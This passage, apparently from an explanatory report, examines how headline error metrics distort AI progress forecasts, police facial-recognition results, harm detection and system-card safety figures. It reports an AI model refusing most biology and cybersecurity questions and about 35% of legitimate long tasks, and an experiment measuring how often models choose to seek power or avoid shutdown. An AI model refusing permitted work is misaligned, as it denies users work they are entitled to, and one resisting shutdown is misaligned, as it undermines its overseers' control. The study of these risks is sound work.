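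| Scale | Average yearly change | Distance from 90% to 99% | Years needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 15 | 9 | 0.6 |
| Log-odds | 0.90 | 2.40 | 2.7 |
| Halvings of the error rate | 1 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

The percentage-point forecast implies an impossible score of 105% after one year. The other two are harder to choose between. They predict 95.7% and 95.0% for the next year, a difference too small for a 1,000-question test to detect, but the first reaches 99.9% in 5.3 years and the second in 6.6.

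At the bottom of the range, forecasts in percentage points err in the opposite direction. If yearly scores are 2%, 4% and 8%, extending the average yearly change gives a score of 50% after 14 years in percentage points, 3.4 years in log-odds and 19 years in halvings of the error rate. So if log-odds rise steadily, a forecaster who uses percentage points will predict progress that is too slow on a hard new test and too fast on one that is nearly solved.

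### Small mistakes in the middle of the curve

A score whose log-odds rise steadily traces an S-shaped curve over time. Near a score of *p*, a small mistake in log-odds changes the score by about *p*(1 − *p*) times the mistake. That multiplier is 0.25 at a score of 50%, but only about 0.02 at 2% or 98%. For a larger mistake, where ability turns out one full unit of log-odds higher than the forecaster expected, the results are:

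| Forecast | Result | Miss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.3% | 3.3 |
| 10% | 23% | 13 |
| 50% | 73% | 23 |
| 90% | 96% | 6 |
| 98% | 99.3% | 1.3 |

If ability rises by one unit a year, the forecaster was exactly a year behind in every row. Someone grading in percentage points would call the third forecast poor and the last one excellent. But the last forecast predicted 2.7 times as many errors as the system made, which would matter to anyone planning how many staff to hire to correct those errors.

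A forecaster's record depends partly on when the questions close. The same misjudgement produces a small error while a test is too hard for every model, a large error while scores are climbing through the middle of the range, and a small error again once the test is saturated.

### The Metaculus tournament

In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned forecasts of AI progress from Metaculus. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed the 69 of 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. For each one, Prieto worked out where the actual value fell in the forecasters' probability distribution. An actual value at the 80th percentile, for example, is one that they had thought 80% likely to be too high. The results differed by type of question:

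| Type of question | Example | Forecasts were |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Best score on a text or image test | Too slow |
| Computing power | Performance of the top graphics chip per dollar | Too fast |
| Publications | New papers in one branch of machine learning | Too fast |
| Economic indicators | Market value of technology companies | Slightly too fast, but compatible with no bias |
| All together | | Not detectably biased |

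The bottom row is correct, but a reader who saw only that row would not know that forecasters made opposite mistakes on different kinds of questions.

The verdict on benchmarks is the same on any scale, because a result at the 80th percentile of a forecast in percentage points is also at the 80th percentile in log-odds. But percentiles do not show the size of a miss. If a forecaster gives a very narrow range, a miss of one percentage point can put the result at the 99th percentile.

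Prieto doubts that every question measured AI progress. Some of the questions on computing power concerned the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers in a six-month period may depend on conference deadlines. Most of the questions closed before or very soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so the tournament is weak evidence about forecasts of today's models.

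### Eighteen months of forecasts

More recent forecasts mostly predicted slower progress than occurred, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did better, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd's own forecasts were wrong on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, among others.

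Some forecasts overestimated the pace of progress. AI 2027, a scenario of rapid progress, predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. The best score was 74.5%, according to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, in which Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario. A separate survey predicted 88% by the end of 2025.

Here are four of these forecasts on three scales, with negative numbers for a forecast that was too fast:

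| Forecast | Predicted | Reached | Miss in points | Miss in log-odds | Predicted error rate divided by actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September 2026 | 62 | 3.5 | 11 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 (Todd) | 23% | 53% by end of 2025 | 30 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 4% | 5.7% | 1.7 | 0.4 | 1.02 |
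| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 (survey) | 88% | 81% | −7 | −0.5 | 0.63 |

The choice of scale doesn't affect whether each forecast overestimated or underestimated progress, because every scale puts the predicted and actual scores in the same order. It does affect how large the misses look relative to each other. In percentage points, the LiveCodeBench Pro miss is over four times the SWE-bench miss. In error ratios they are almost the same size, since the LiveCodeBench Pro forecast predicted too many errors by a factor of 1.6 and the SWE-bench forecast predicted too few by the same factor. A grader who averaged the two misses would conclude that forecasters expected much too little progress if they used percentage points, but were about right if they used error ratios.

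The pattern also fits forecasters thinking in percentage points, as they predicted too little progress on tests where scores were low and too much on one where scores were already high. Todd admits to making this mistake by not appreciating that a rise from 2% to 4% is comparable to one from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%. In log-odds, those three rises are 0.71, 0.81 and 0.20.

We can roughly estimate how much this mattered for the FrontierMath forecast. Todd had also predicted 97% in 2030. If both predictions refer to the end of the year, they imply progress of about 16 percentage points or 1.1 units of log-odds a year. The actual score at the end of 2025 was 40%. Adding a year of progress at Todd's implied rate gives 56% when measured in percentage points and 66% when measured in log-odds. Using log-odds, the better scale, therefore closes 10 points of the 38-point gap between 56% and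 the 94% that models reached. The rest of the gap remains because progress in log-odds was roughly four times as fast as Todd's predictions implied.

Todd's other explanation is that in early 2025, when it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, Todd often forecast a value halfway between the faster trend and the older one. Todd corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and has forecast more accurately since, but the improvement doesn't show which correction mattered more because Todd made them together.

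Even the summary of a track record depends on how the grader combines the results. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within categories of prediction and concluded that quantitative progress was running at about 65% of the pace in AI 2027. Averaging the individual predictions gave 75%, and taking their median gave 84%. In July, with more data, the preliminary headline estimate rose to 75%.

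### Cotra's forecast of the time horizon

On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20% chance of it being under about 15 hours and a 20% chance of it being over about 40. Claude Opus 4.5 held the record at the time, at about five hours. Within weeks, METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, and on 5 March Cotra called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the year-end figure would be over 100 hours.

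The new estimate had not passed 24 hours, and it was very uncertain. The newsletter Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Cotra did not take the number literally and relied partly on the results for individual tasks. METR's suite had 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably. With ten months of the year left, Cotra no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks in December.

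By November, as Faisal reports, the best models could finish tasks of about a working week. If that is a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the size of Cotra's miss can be expressed in several ways:

- The horizon was 16 hours longer than the forecast, or 67% longer.
- It was about 0.7 doublings longer, which is under three months of progress at the reported doubling time of 3.6 months.
- On a 24-hour task, a model would succeed about 61% of the time instead of 50%, assuming that log-odds fall by 0.6 per doubling of task length.

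The forecast was too slow by all these measures, but 40 hours was at the edge of Cotra's stated range, so the original forecast looks much better than the retraction suggests. If the working week is an 80% horizon, the 50% horizon is about 200 hours, and even the revised guess of over 100 hours was cautious. The same uncertainty affects one of Todd's forecasts, an 80% horizon of six hours by the end of 2026. That forecast would be close to right if the working week is a 50% horizon, since the 80% horizon would then be about eight hours, but much too low if the working week is an 80% horizon.

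The choice of trend can explain this miss, but percentage-point thinking can't, because Cotra was already working on a logarithmic scale. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives METR's doubling times as 196 days for 2019 to 2025 and 131 days since 2023. A year of growth from five hours leads to about 18 hours at the slower rate and 34 at the faster one. Cotra's 24 hours implies a doubling about every 160 days, almost midway between the two rates, which is the same compromise Todd made.

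The flat stretch in difficulty that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes may have made that choice harder, because horizons should have grown unusually fast while models were crossing it. They put the horizon of GPT-4, from 2023, at 4 minutes, and GPT-5 had passed two hours by August 2025. The doubling time of 3.6 months reported in November suggests that the faster trend continued afterwards, though a forecaster could reasonably have expected it to fade.

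### Growth curves that fit equally well

A forecast also needs a shape for future growth, and past results may not settle which one is right. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fitted four shapes to METR's results, using a model that estimates the ability of each AI system and the difficulty of each task together. The four fitted the past about equally well, but they give different dates for the 50% horizon to reach a given length:

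| Growth of the time horizon | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Steady exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law in ability, faster than exponential here | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic in ability, also faster than exponential | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

The 125-year threshold comes from one forecast of when AI could fully automate coding. The steady and quadratic curves predict dates ten months apart for one month of work and more than two and a half years apart for 125 years of work, so the disagreement grows as the forecast goes further beyond the data. Each date is also uncertain. The 95% interval for the steady curve at 125 years runs from June 2031 to October 2033. Such intervals are too narrow because the analysis treats human task times as exactly known.

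The main analysis used only METR's newer data. In the comments, a METR researcher pointed out that some of the curves would probably fit badly if the data went back to GPT-2 in 2019. The writer then refitted the four curves to all the models and found that they still scored about equally, although the oldest models added a bend that none of the smooth curves followed well.

METR defends its exponential trend by pointing out that it fitted data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It rejects a curve that levels off because growth in horizons has shown no sign of slowing, and because small changes in the early part of such a curve can produce very different ceilings.

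In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted models' time horizons with a curve that levels off, and estimated that growth had started to slow on 6 June 2025. They reached this result by minimising squared errors in the horizon itself, whereas METR minimises squared errors in its logarithm. On the raw scale, a 10% error in GPT-5's horizon of 137 minutes counts more than 1,000 times as much as a 10% error in GPT-4's horizon of 4 minutes, so a few recent models determine the curve. On the logarithmic scale, the two errors count equally.

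This forecast implied a ceiling of roughly four hours at most, because an S-shaped curve levels off at twice its height at the midpoint and the best horizons in June 2025 were under two hours. METR published its estimate for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the month the paper appeared, and even the lower end of the interval, 5.3 hours, was above that ceiling. Ge and colleagues also proposed a second model, with separate curves for basic ability and step-by-step reasoning, which stays close to METR's trend until July 2026 and then flattens. The growth reported in November is evidence against that model too, though it covers only a few months. Ge and colleagues had presented both models as plausible alternatives rather than firm predictions, and acknowledged that their comparison with METR's fit was unfair because the two methods minimise different errors.

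### The dispute over 80% horizons

*METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* also argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. Tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, so a model's success rate on a task of typical difficulty differs from its average over all tasks of that length. Suppose a third of the tasks are easy, a third typical and a third hard, and a model succeeds on 99%, 80% and 17% of them. Its typical success rate is 80%, but its average is 65%. It would average 80% only on shorter tasks. The 50% horizon doesn't have this problem, because rates such as 95%, 50% and 5% still average 50%.

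The analysis estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon at about 110 minutes on typical tasks and about 5 minutes on average, while METR had published 42 minutes. METR researchers replied that they fit their curve to every task, including hard ones, so it already comes close to the average. The writer conceded that describing METR's method as measuring typical tasks was wrong. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and found 80% horizons about twice as long as the published ones. He or she suspected that the published ones were shorter because errors in guessed task times had been treated as real differences in difficulty.

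METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests raising 80% horizons by perhaps 20%, though anything from no change to a 50% increase is hard to rule out. The claim of a tenfold overstatement therefore looks weak.

Even if it were right, it would change forecast dates less than it changes the horizons, because dividing every horizon by the same number delays reaching any given task length by a fixed number of doublings. On the steady exponential curve, switching from typical to average success moves the date for month-long tasks at 80% from February 2029 to October 2030. Switching from the steady curve to the quadratic one brings the October 2030 date forward to January 2029, so the assumed shape of growth matters about as much as the disputed definition. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in human task times as large as the usual difference between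 people would change horizons by a smaller factor, 2.3, which would shift forecast dates by about four months at the recent doubling time.

Changing the tasks can alter the verdict on a forecast even when changing the scale cannot. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that METR's 80% horizon was progressing at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from their April 2025 model, and at 0.66 times the pace of a faster trajectory they had published by mistake. Naam calculates that the task lengths in the original AI 2027 scenario were 111 times OpenAI's internal 80% horizon and 114 times Google's. The forecast was therefore about right or moderately too fast on METR's tasks, but far too fast by the internal measures. However, the internal figures may include impossible requests and may be based on timings of different people, and the forecasters were not trying to predict them.

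### Pace or metric

Many forecasters misjudged how quickly spending would grow and methods would improve, and a different metric would not have corrected that. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July. Revenue has no ceiling at 100% to distort the trend. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve an open mathematics problem such as a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. AI agents at OpenAI found a computer-checked solution to one in September 2026, which Todd had given only a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

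The pace of progress has been changing. The forum post *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) puts the doubling time of METR's horizon at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* attributes about 46% of the growth in horizons to better algorithms and the rest to more computing power. On that estimate, if computing power had stopped growing, a doubling time of 131 days would have become about 285. A forecaster who expected investment to stall would therefore have predicted much slower progress than occurred, even with a perfectly chosen scale.

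The largest recent surprise was also about speed. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from METR's study of Anthropic that AI is now making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been, relative to historical rates. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. They now think an AI system able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

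Pace explains more of the misses in this record than scale does. It accounts for about three quarters of the FrontierMath gap in the rough calculation above, and for the misses on revenue and mathematics. It also explains Cotra's miss, since that forecast already used doublings. Scale mainly affects how large a benchmark miss looks and which of two misses looks worse.

The pace explanation fits the Metaculus tournament less well. If forecasters had generally underestimated investment, they should have expected computing power to grow more slowly than it did, but they expected it to grow faster. Part of the reason may be that the questions counted supercomputers that have little to do with AI. Even so, the choice of what to forecast explains more of the forecasters' record than any general tendency to expect slow progress.

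A surprise about pace can also depend on the metric. The 1.7-fold estimate rests largely on METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, which depends on treating points on a capability index as equal. If progress had sped up only 1.3 times, the low end of what METR thought plausible, and AI caused 80% of the increase, as METR guesses, then AI would have sped up progress only about 1.24 times. The forecasters would then have had much less reason to revise their dates.

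## Error rates in safety claims

British police search a national database of about 19 million custody photographs around 25,000 times a month, usually to identify someone from security camera or phone footage. In December 2025 the government published a test of the software they use. The results supported claims both that the software was accurate and that it was biased.

### One police test, two conclusions

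The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the test. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, who were actors, extras and police cadets, and a gallery of about 180,000 custody photographs. It ran 3,513 searches for volunteers who were in the gallery and 3,914 for volunteers who were not. With no threshold, the software put the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, or 99.91%. Higher thresholds gave these results:

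| Threshold | Enrolled people found | Searches for absent people that returned someone (FPIR) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% |

The Home Office told the public in its *Summary* (2025) that, at the setting police use, the software finds an enrolled person in over 99% of searches, but it gave no false positive rate for that setting. In the laboratory's results, the software exceeds 99% only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, where the false positive identification rate (FPIR) is about 2.7% or higher.

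The evidence of bias came from breaking the results down by ethnicity:

| Volunteers | Found at 0.80 | FPIR at 0.80 | Found at 0.90 | FPIR at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 99.4% | 4.0% | 97.9% | 0.0% |
| Black | 99.2% | 5.5% | 86.9% | 0.0% |
| White | 98.7% | 0.04% | 91.3% | 0.0% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the software found nearly everyone in all three groups, though it found white volunteers slightly less often. The bias appears only in searches for people who were not in the gallery, and a headline about finding enrolled people would omit those searches. At 0.90, the false positives disappear, but the software misses 13% of Black volunteers and only 2% of Asian volunteers.

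The two kinds of error also affect different people. A miss may let a suspect go unidentified. A false positive flags someone in the database who resembles the suspect, is usually of the same ethnicity and sex, and may have had nothing to do with the crime.

The size of the bias depends on the threshold and on whether it is stated as a ratio or a difference. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that false positives were almost 100 times as frequent for Black women as for white women at some settings. That ratio comes from a threshold of 0.80, where the rates were 9.9% and 0.1%. At 0.70 the rates were 71.6% and 14.9%, so the ratio was less than five, but the gap had grown from about 10 percentage points to 57. The hundredfold ratio is imprecise because the rate for white women rests on very few false positives, but the difference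 is far too large to be chance.

The laboratory also calculated which groups the wrong top candidates would come from in searches for people not in the database, if the people searched for had the same demographic mix as those arrested by police. At a threshold of 0.70, 29% of these wrong candidates would be white men and 9% would be Black women. White men would be the largest group despite having the lowest false positive rate, because they account for about 69% of arrests. Black women account for about 1% of arrests, so their share of the wrong candidates would be about nine times their share of arrests.

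### A threshold raised and lowered

Police chiefs had learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. According to Wilding and Boffey, the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. Police forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the following month the decision was reversed. Internal documents show that the higher threshold had cut the share of searches producing a possible match from 56% to 14%.

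At 25,000 searches a month, that is a fall from 14,000 searches with a possible match to 3,500. It sounds like a large loss of evidence, but the figures count correct and false leads together. Two invented breakdowns of 100 searches fit them equally well:

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few suspects in the database | 20 correct, 36 false | 14 correct, 0 false | 6 correct, 36 false |
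| Many suspects in the database | 46 correct, 10 false | 14 correct, 0 false | 32 correct, 10 false |

The higher threshold mostly removed innocent people from investigations in the first case and real suspects in the second. The police would need to know how many of the lost leads had been correct to judge how much the change had harmed their investigations.

The laboratory's results can't settle this. Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost matches for only about 7% of the enrolled volunteers, but their photographs were in focus and generally good, while police sometimes search with blurred ones. The national database is also about 100 times as large as the test gallery, so a search has many more chances to match a stranger at any given threshold.

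Police defend the lower threshold by saying that the software only suggests candidates, and that a trained operator and then an investigator must check each one. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches. The argument is reasonable if the checks work, but Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) reports that the police inspectorate found some investigators did not know a match was only a lead, and some acted on a match without enough further enquiry. The inspectorate also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

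Outsiders could not easily have assessed the trade-off, because the Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had told it about the bias, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police chiefs. In November 2026, the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) set out the government's plans for a new law and an independent body with powers to enforce standards.

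### Detecting rare harms

Most alarms in the cancer contest were false because abnormal images were rare, and the problem is worse for rarer harms. Suppose a developer monitors 10 million conversations with a chatbot, and one in 100,000 is harmful. That makes 100 harmful conversations. The developer can run its detector at either of two thresholds:

| Setting | Harmful conversations caught | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of alarms that are correct |
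|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 95%, 1% false positive rate | 95 | about 100,000 | 0.1% |
| Catches 60%, 0.01% false positive rate | 60 | about 1,000 | 6% |

The looser setting catches 35 more harmful conversations but raises 99,000 more false alarms, about 2,800 for each extra catch. For half of the alarms to be correct while 60% of harmful conversations are still caught, the false positive rate would have to be about six in a million.

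The area under the ROC curve can hide this problem. It averages the catch rate over all false positive rates, and those below 0.1% make up only a thousandth of the range. Suppose detector X catches nothing until its false positive rate reaches 1%, and catches everything from there on. Detector Y catches 60% of harmful conversations with no false positives and does no better than chance on the rest. X has the larger area, 0.99 compared with 0.80, but at a false positive rate of 0.01% it catches none of the 100 harmful conversations, while Y catches 60.

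X could still be useful as a first filter. At a false positive rate of 1%, it would reduce 10 million conversations to about 100,000 for a slower, more careful system to examine. If that system caught 95% of the harmful conversations it received and wrongly flagged 1% of the others, about 95 correct alarms and 1,000 false ones would remain, which is better than Y does alone. This assumes that the second system doesn't tend to flag the same harmless conversations as the first, which may be optimistic.

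The same arithmetic applies to cameras that scan crowds. Bot Mutiny reports on a police trial in Western Australia in which cameras scanned 1,380,882 faces and the police made 122 arrests and counted nine incorrect alerts. That is one mistake in about 153,000 faces. It is also one mistake in about 15 alerts, if each arrest came from a separate correct alert and there were no other correct alerts. An officer deciding whether to trust an alert needs the second rate, though a person in the crowd may care more about the first. Civil Liberties Australia disputes how the police calculated their error rate.

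### The precedent from privacy research

Privacy researchers test whether a trained model leaks information by trying to tell which people's records were in its training data. Most studies headlined average accuracy or the area under the ROC curve, but *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) argued that these averages fail to show whether anyone's privacy is at risk.

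"Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles" compares two hypothetical methods for guessing whether a person's data was used to train a model. One is always right about a known 0.1% of people and guesses at random for everyone else. The other is right 50.05% of the time for every person. Both have an average accuracy of 50.05%, but the first exposes some people completely and the second is practically useless.

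A real method showed the opposite weakness. It could not reliably identify training records, although its accuracy of about 60% looks worrying. Among the 1% of records it was most confident had been in the training data, it was right only 48% of the time. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it identified none of the training records.

Carlini and colleagues recommended reporting the share of records identified at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, along with the full curve on logarithmic axes. They preferred this to the share of correct identifications because prevalence is often unknown. At low false positive rates, their method identified about ten times as many records as earlier methods did, so some models that had passed the older tests may have been less private than they seemed.

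Researchers still follow this recommendation. *LeakBoost* (2026) calls a focus on low false positive rates the convention in recent work and treats the area under the full curve as supplementary. It also reports the area under only the part of the curve with low false positive rates, a measure that depends less on a single threshold.

### Safety figures in system cards

Developers publish safety results for a new model in a system card, which describes the model's abilities, risks and tests. In the card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic gives "harmless response rates" for single-turn harmful requests and describes them as high. Anthropic reports refusals of benign requests and behaviour in longer conversations separately.

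A harmless response rate is a success rate. A developer could also report failures, count several attempts at each request, or give the worst category of harm in place of the average. These choices matter a great deal when failures are rare. Suppose a model is tested on ten equally large categories of harmful request. It fails on 0.1% of requests in nine of them and on 5% in the tenth. Its developer could then report any of these figures:

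| What the developer reports | Result |
|---|---|
| Average success rate, one attempt | 99.4% |
| Average failure rate, one attempt | 0.6% |
| Failure rate in the worst category, one attempt | 5% |
| Requests in the worst category with at least one failure in ten attempts | 5% to 40% |

The last figure is 40% if every request has the same chance of failing on each independent attempt, and 5% if the same requests always fail. Two companies whose cards show 99.4% and 40% could therefore have equally safe models. The average also depends on how many requests the developer writes for each category, so adding more requests in the nine easy categories would improve it without any change in the model.

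A company's definition of a failure can also change between models. Anthropic says that Opus 5's safeguards match those of its earlier model Claude Fable 5, except that they allow users at all access levels to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Its later card for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a similar change to that model's safeguards. The newer safeguards will look weaker on a test that counts help with this work as harmful, but a test that follows the current policy will count the same responses as acceptable, and perhaps as an improvement because the safeguards turn away fewer legitimate users.

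A high harmless response rate also means little without the rate of unnecessary refusals, since a model that refused everything would score 100%. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes outside tests of Fable 5. The testing company Vals AI reported that the model refused nearly all questions on biology and cybersecurity. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, evaluators reported that it refused about 35% of tasks and passed work to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. These refusals also affected its capability scores. Vals AI published one set that included the weaker model's answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure.

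Anthropic acknowledged the trade-off when it apologized for using some safeguards that users could not see, in a statement quoted by the newsletter writer thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The company said that visible safeguards would be easier to work around, so keeping them robust would mean more false positives until it improved its classifiers, the systems that flag risky requests. A card that gave only the harmless response rate would show the benefit of that decision but not the additional false positives.

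### What zero failures can show

A test with no failures does not show that the failure rate is zero. If a system fails with probability *p* on each independent test, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

1. Set (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.
2. Take natural logarithms, which gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0.
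3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The police test had no false positives in 3,914 searches at a threshold of 0.90, so the bound is 3/3,914, or about 0.08%. If police ran 25,000 searches a month for people who were not in the database, that rate would mean up to 19 false positives each month.

Even this bound is too optimistic, because the searches used only 401 people and several photographs of the same person are not independent tests. If someone's face is easily confused with another person's, most of their photographs may produce false positives. Counting people instead of searches raises the bound to about 0.75%, or 187 false positives a month. For the 60 Black women, the bound is about 5%. So finding no false positives in any group at 0.90 is weak evidence that the groups' true rates are equal.

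Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that, over a range of thresholds, the algorithm chosen to replace the current one found 100% of enrolled people, with a false positive rate of 0% for all groups. This is much better than the current software, which missed 8% of enrolled people when set to avoid false positives. But the laboratory used a similar set of photographs, so the bounds on the true error rates are probably similar too.

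### Small rates and large numbers of users

For a widely used chatbot, a bound that looks tiny can allow an enormous number of failures. If a billion people each send one request a day, clean tests of different sizes are compatible with these daily totals:

| Tests with no failures | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 million |
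| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

The true number could be far lower, or zero. The bound also assumes that the test requests resemble real ones. If testers write difficult requests, ordinary users will probably see fewer failures than the table's upper bound, while determined attackers may see more.

The number of failures can rise even when the failure rate falls, because use may grow faster than the rate falls. The rate is the better measure of whether the model has improved, but anyone who has to deal with the failures, such as a hospital or a police force, needs to know the number.

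### Forecasting rare behaviour

No developer can run billions of tests before each release. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate the risk from far fewer tests. Most of the team worked at Anthropic.

An ordinary test runs each request once and records whether the model misbehaved. Jones and colleagues instead estimate the probability that each request produces the bad behaviour, even if that probability is far too small to show up in one run. They then look at how the highest probability grows as the number of requests increases:

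1. Measure the probability *p* for each request in a test set of, say, 1,000.
2. Convert each one to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating them to the logarithm of the number of requests among which one such score would be expected.
4. Extend the line to the number of requests expected after release.

On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies the logarithm of the highest probability by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a 0.01% chance of producing the behaviour and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 0.1% chance. The natural logarithms are −9.21 and −6.91, so the factor is 0.75. Extending the line gives:

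| Number of requests | Chance that the riskiest one produces the behaviour |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 2% |
| 1 million | 5% |
| 1 billion | 29% |

Running 1,000 requests once each would almost certainly show no failures. The forecast nevertheless warns that some requests among a billion would fail often.

The failure probability of the riskiest request is only one possible headline metric. Jones and colleagues also forecast the share of requests whose failure probability exceeds a chosen level, and the chance that at least one request in the set leads to a failure. That chance can be high even if no single request is very risky. If each of 500,000 requests has a one in 100,000 chance of failing, at least one failure is more than 99% likely.

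In their main experiment, the team forecast whether models would give out dangerous chemical or biological information. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the highest probability of such an answer among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the probabilities was too low 72% of the time. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

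How large the remaining errors look depends on the scale. The average miss was less than two percentage points, but nearly all the probabilities were tiny. On a logarithmic scale, the average miss was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. The method usually works well, with 72% of the forecasts within one power of ten, but the others must have missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average.

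A second experiment tested how often a model would choose to seek power or avoid being shut down when given various roles, such as medical or sales assistant. Forecasts of how many roles would lead to such choices were off by about one order of magnitude on average, compared with four for the simpler method. A model wrote the multiple-choice questions, and Jones and colleagues caution that the answers may not reflect what a model does in open-ended work.

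The greatest uncertainty comes from extrapolating from tests to release. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts over at most three powers of ten, but going from 1,000 tests to a billion requests spans six. They expect the line to continue, though a small error in its slope matters more the further the line is extended. If the factor in the example were 0.85 instead of 0.75, the riskiest of a billion requests would have a 7% chance of producing the behaviour instead of 29%.

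Safety claims based on error rates also assume that requests after release come from the same mix as those in the test. That may hold for ordinary use, especially if the developer draws its tests from past conversations. It is least likely to hold for people who study a model's responses and adapt to them, whom developers have most reason to worry about.

### Rates weighted by harm

Even a perfect forecast of how often a model will misbehave leaves out how much damage each incident does. Fogelson and colleagues suggest that expected harm may be a better measure, and write it as:

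*H* = *ε* × *r*ᵗ

Here *ε* is the share of tasks on which the model misbehaves, *r* is the factor by which the harm from one incident grows each year, and *t* is the number of years. The misbehaviour rate can't go above 100%, but expected harm has no such limit.

If the misbehaviour rate is multiplied by *q* each year and the damage from each incident by *r*, expected harm is multiplied by *q* × *r*, so it grows whenever *r* is greater than 1/*q*. Suppose misbehaviour declines as slowly as ordinary test errors do in their analysis, halving with every 90-fold increase in compute, and effective compute grows tenfold a year. The rate would then fall by about 30% a year, and expected harm would rise if the damage from each incident grew by more than about 43% a year. If that damage doubled each year, a misbehaviour rate of 1% would fall to 0.17% after five years, but expected harm would be more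 than five times as large.

These numbers are only an illustration. There is no evidence that misbehaviour follows the same curve as ordinary errors, and nobody has measured *r*, which might even be below one if better safeguards limit what a misbehaving model can do. The argument therefore means that a falling misbehaviour rate is not enough to show that expected harm is falling, but it gives no reason to think that harm is rising now. Developers could begin to estimate *r* by recording the damage from real incidents, but the total may depend mostly on a few very serious incidents, which may not have happened yet.

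## Rules for reporting error metrics

Readers can correct for a badly chosen headline metric only if the report also gives the other figures they need. People who test biometric systems, which recognise faces, fingerprints or irises, have had an international standard on what to report since 2006. AI testing has only partial guidance, most of it published since 2025.

### What the biometrics standard requires

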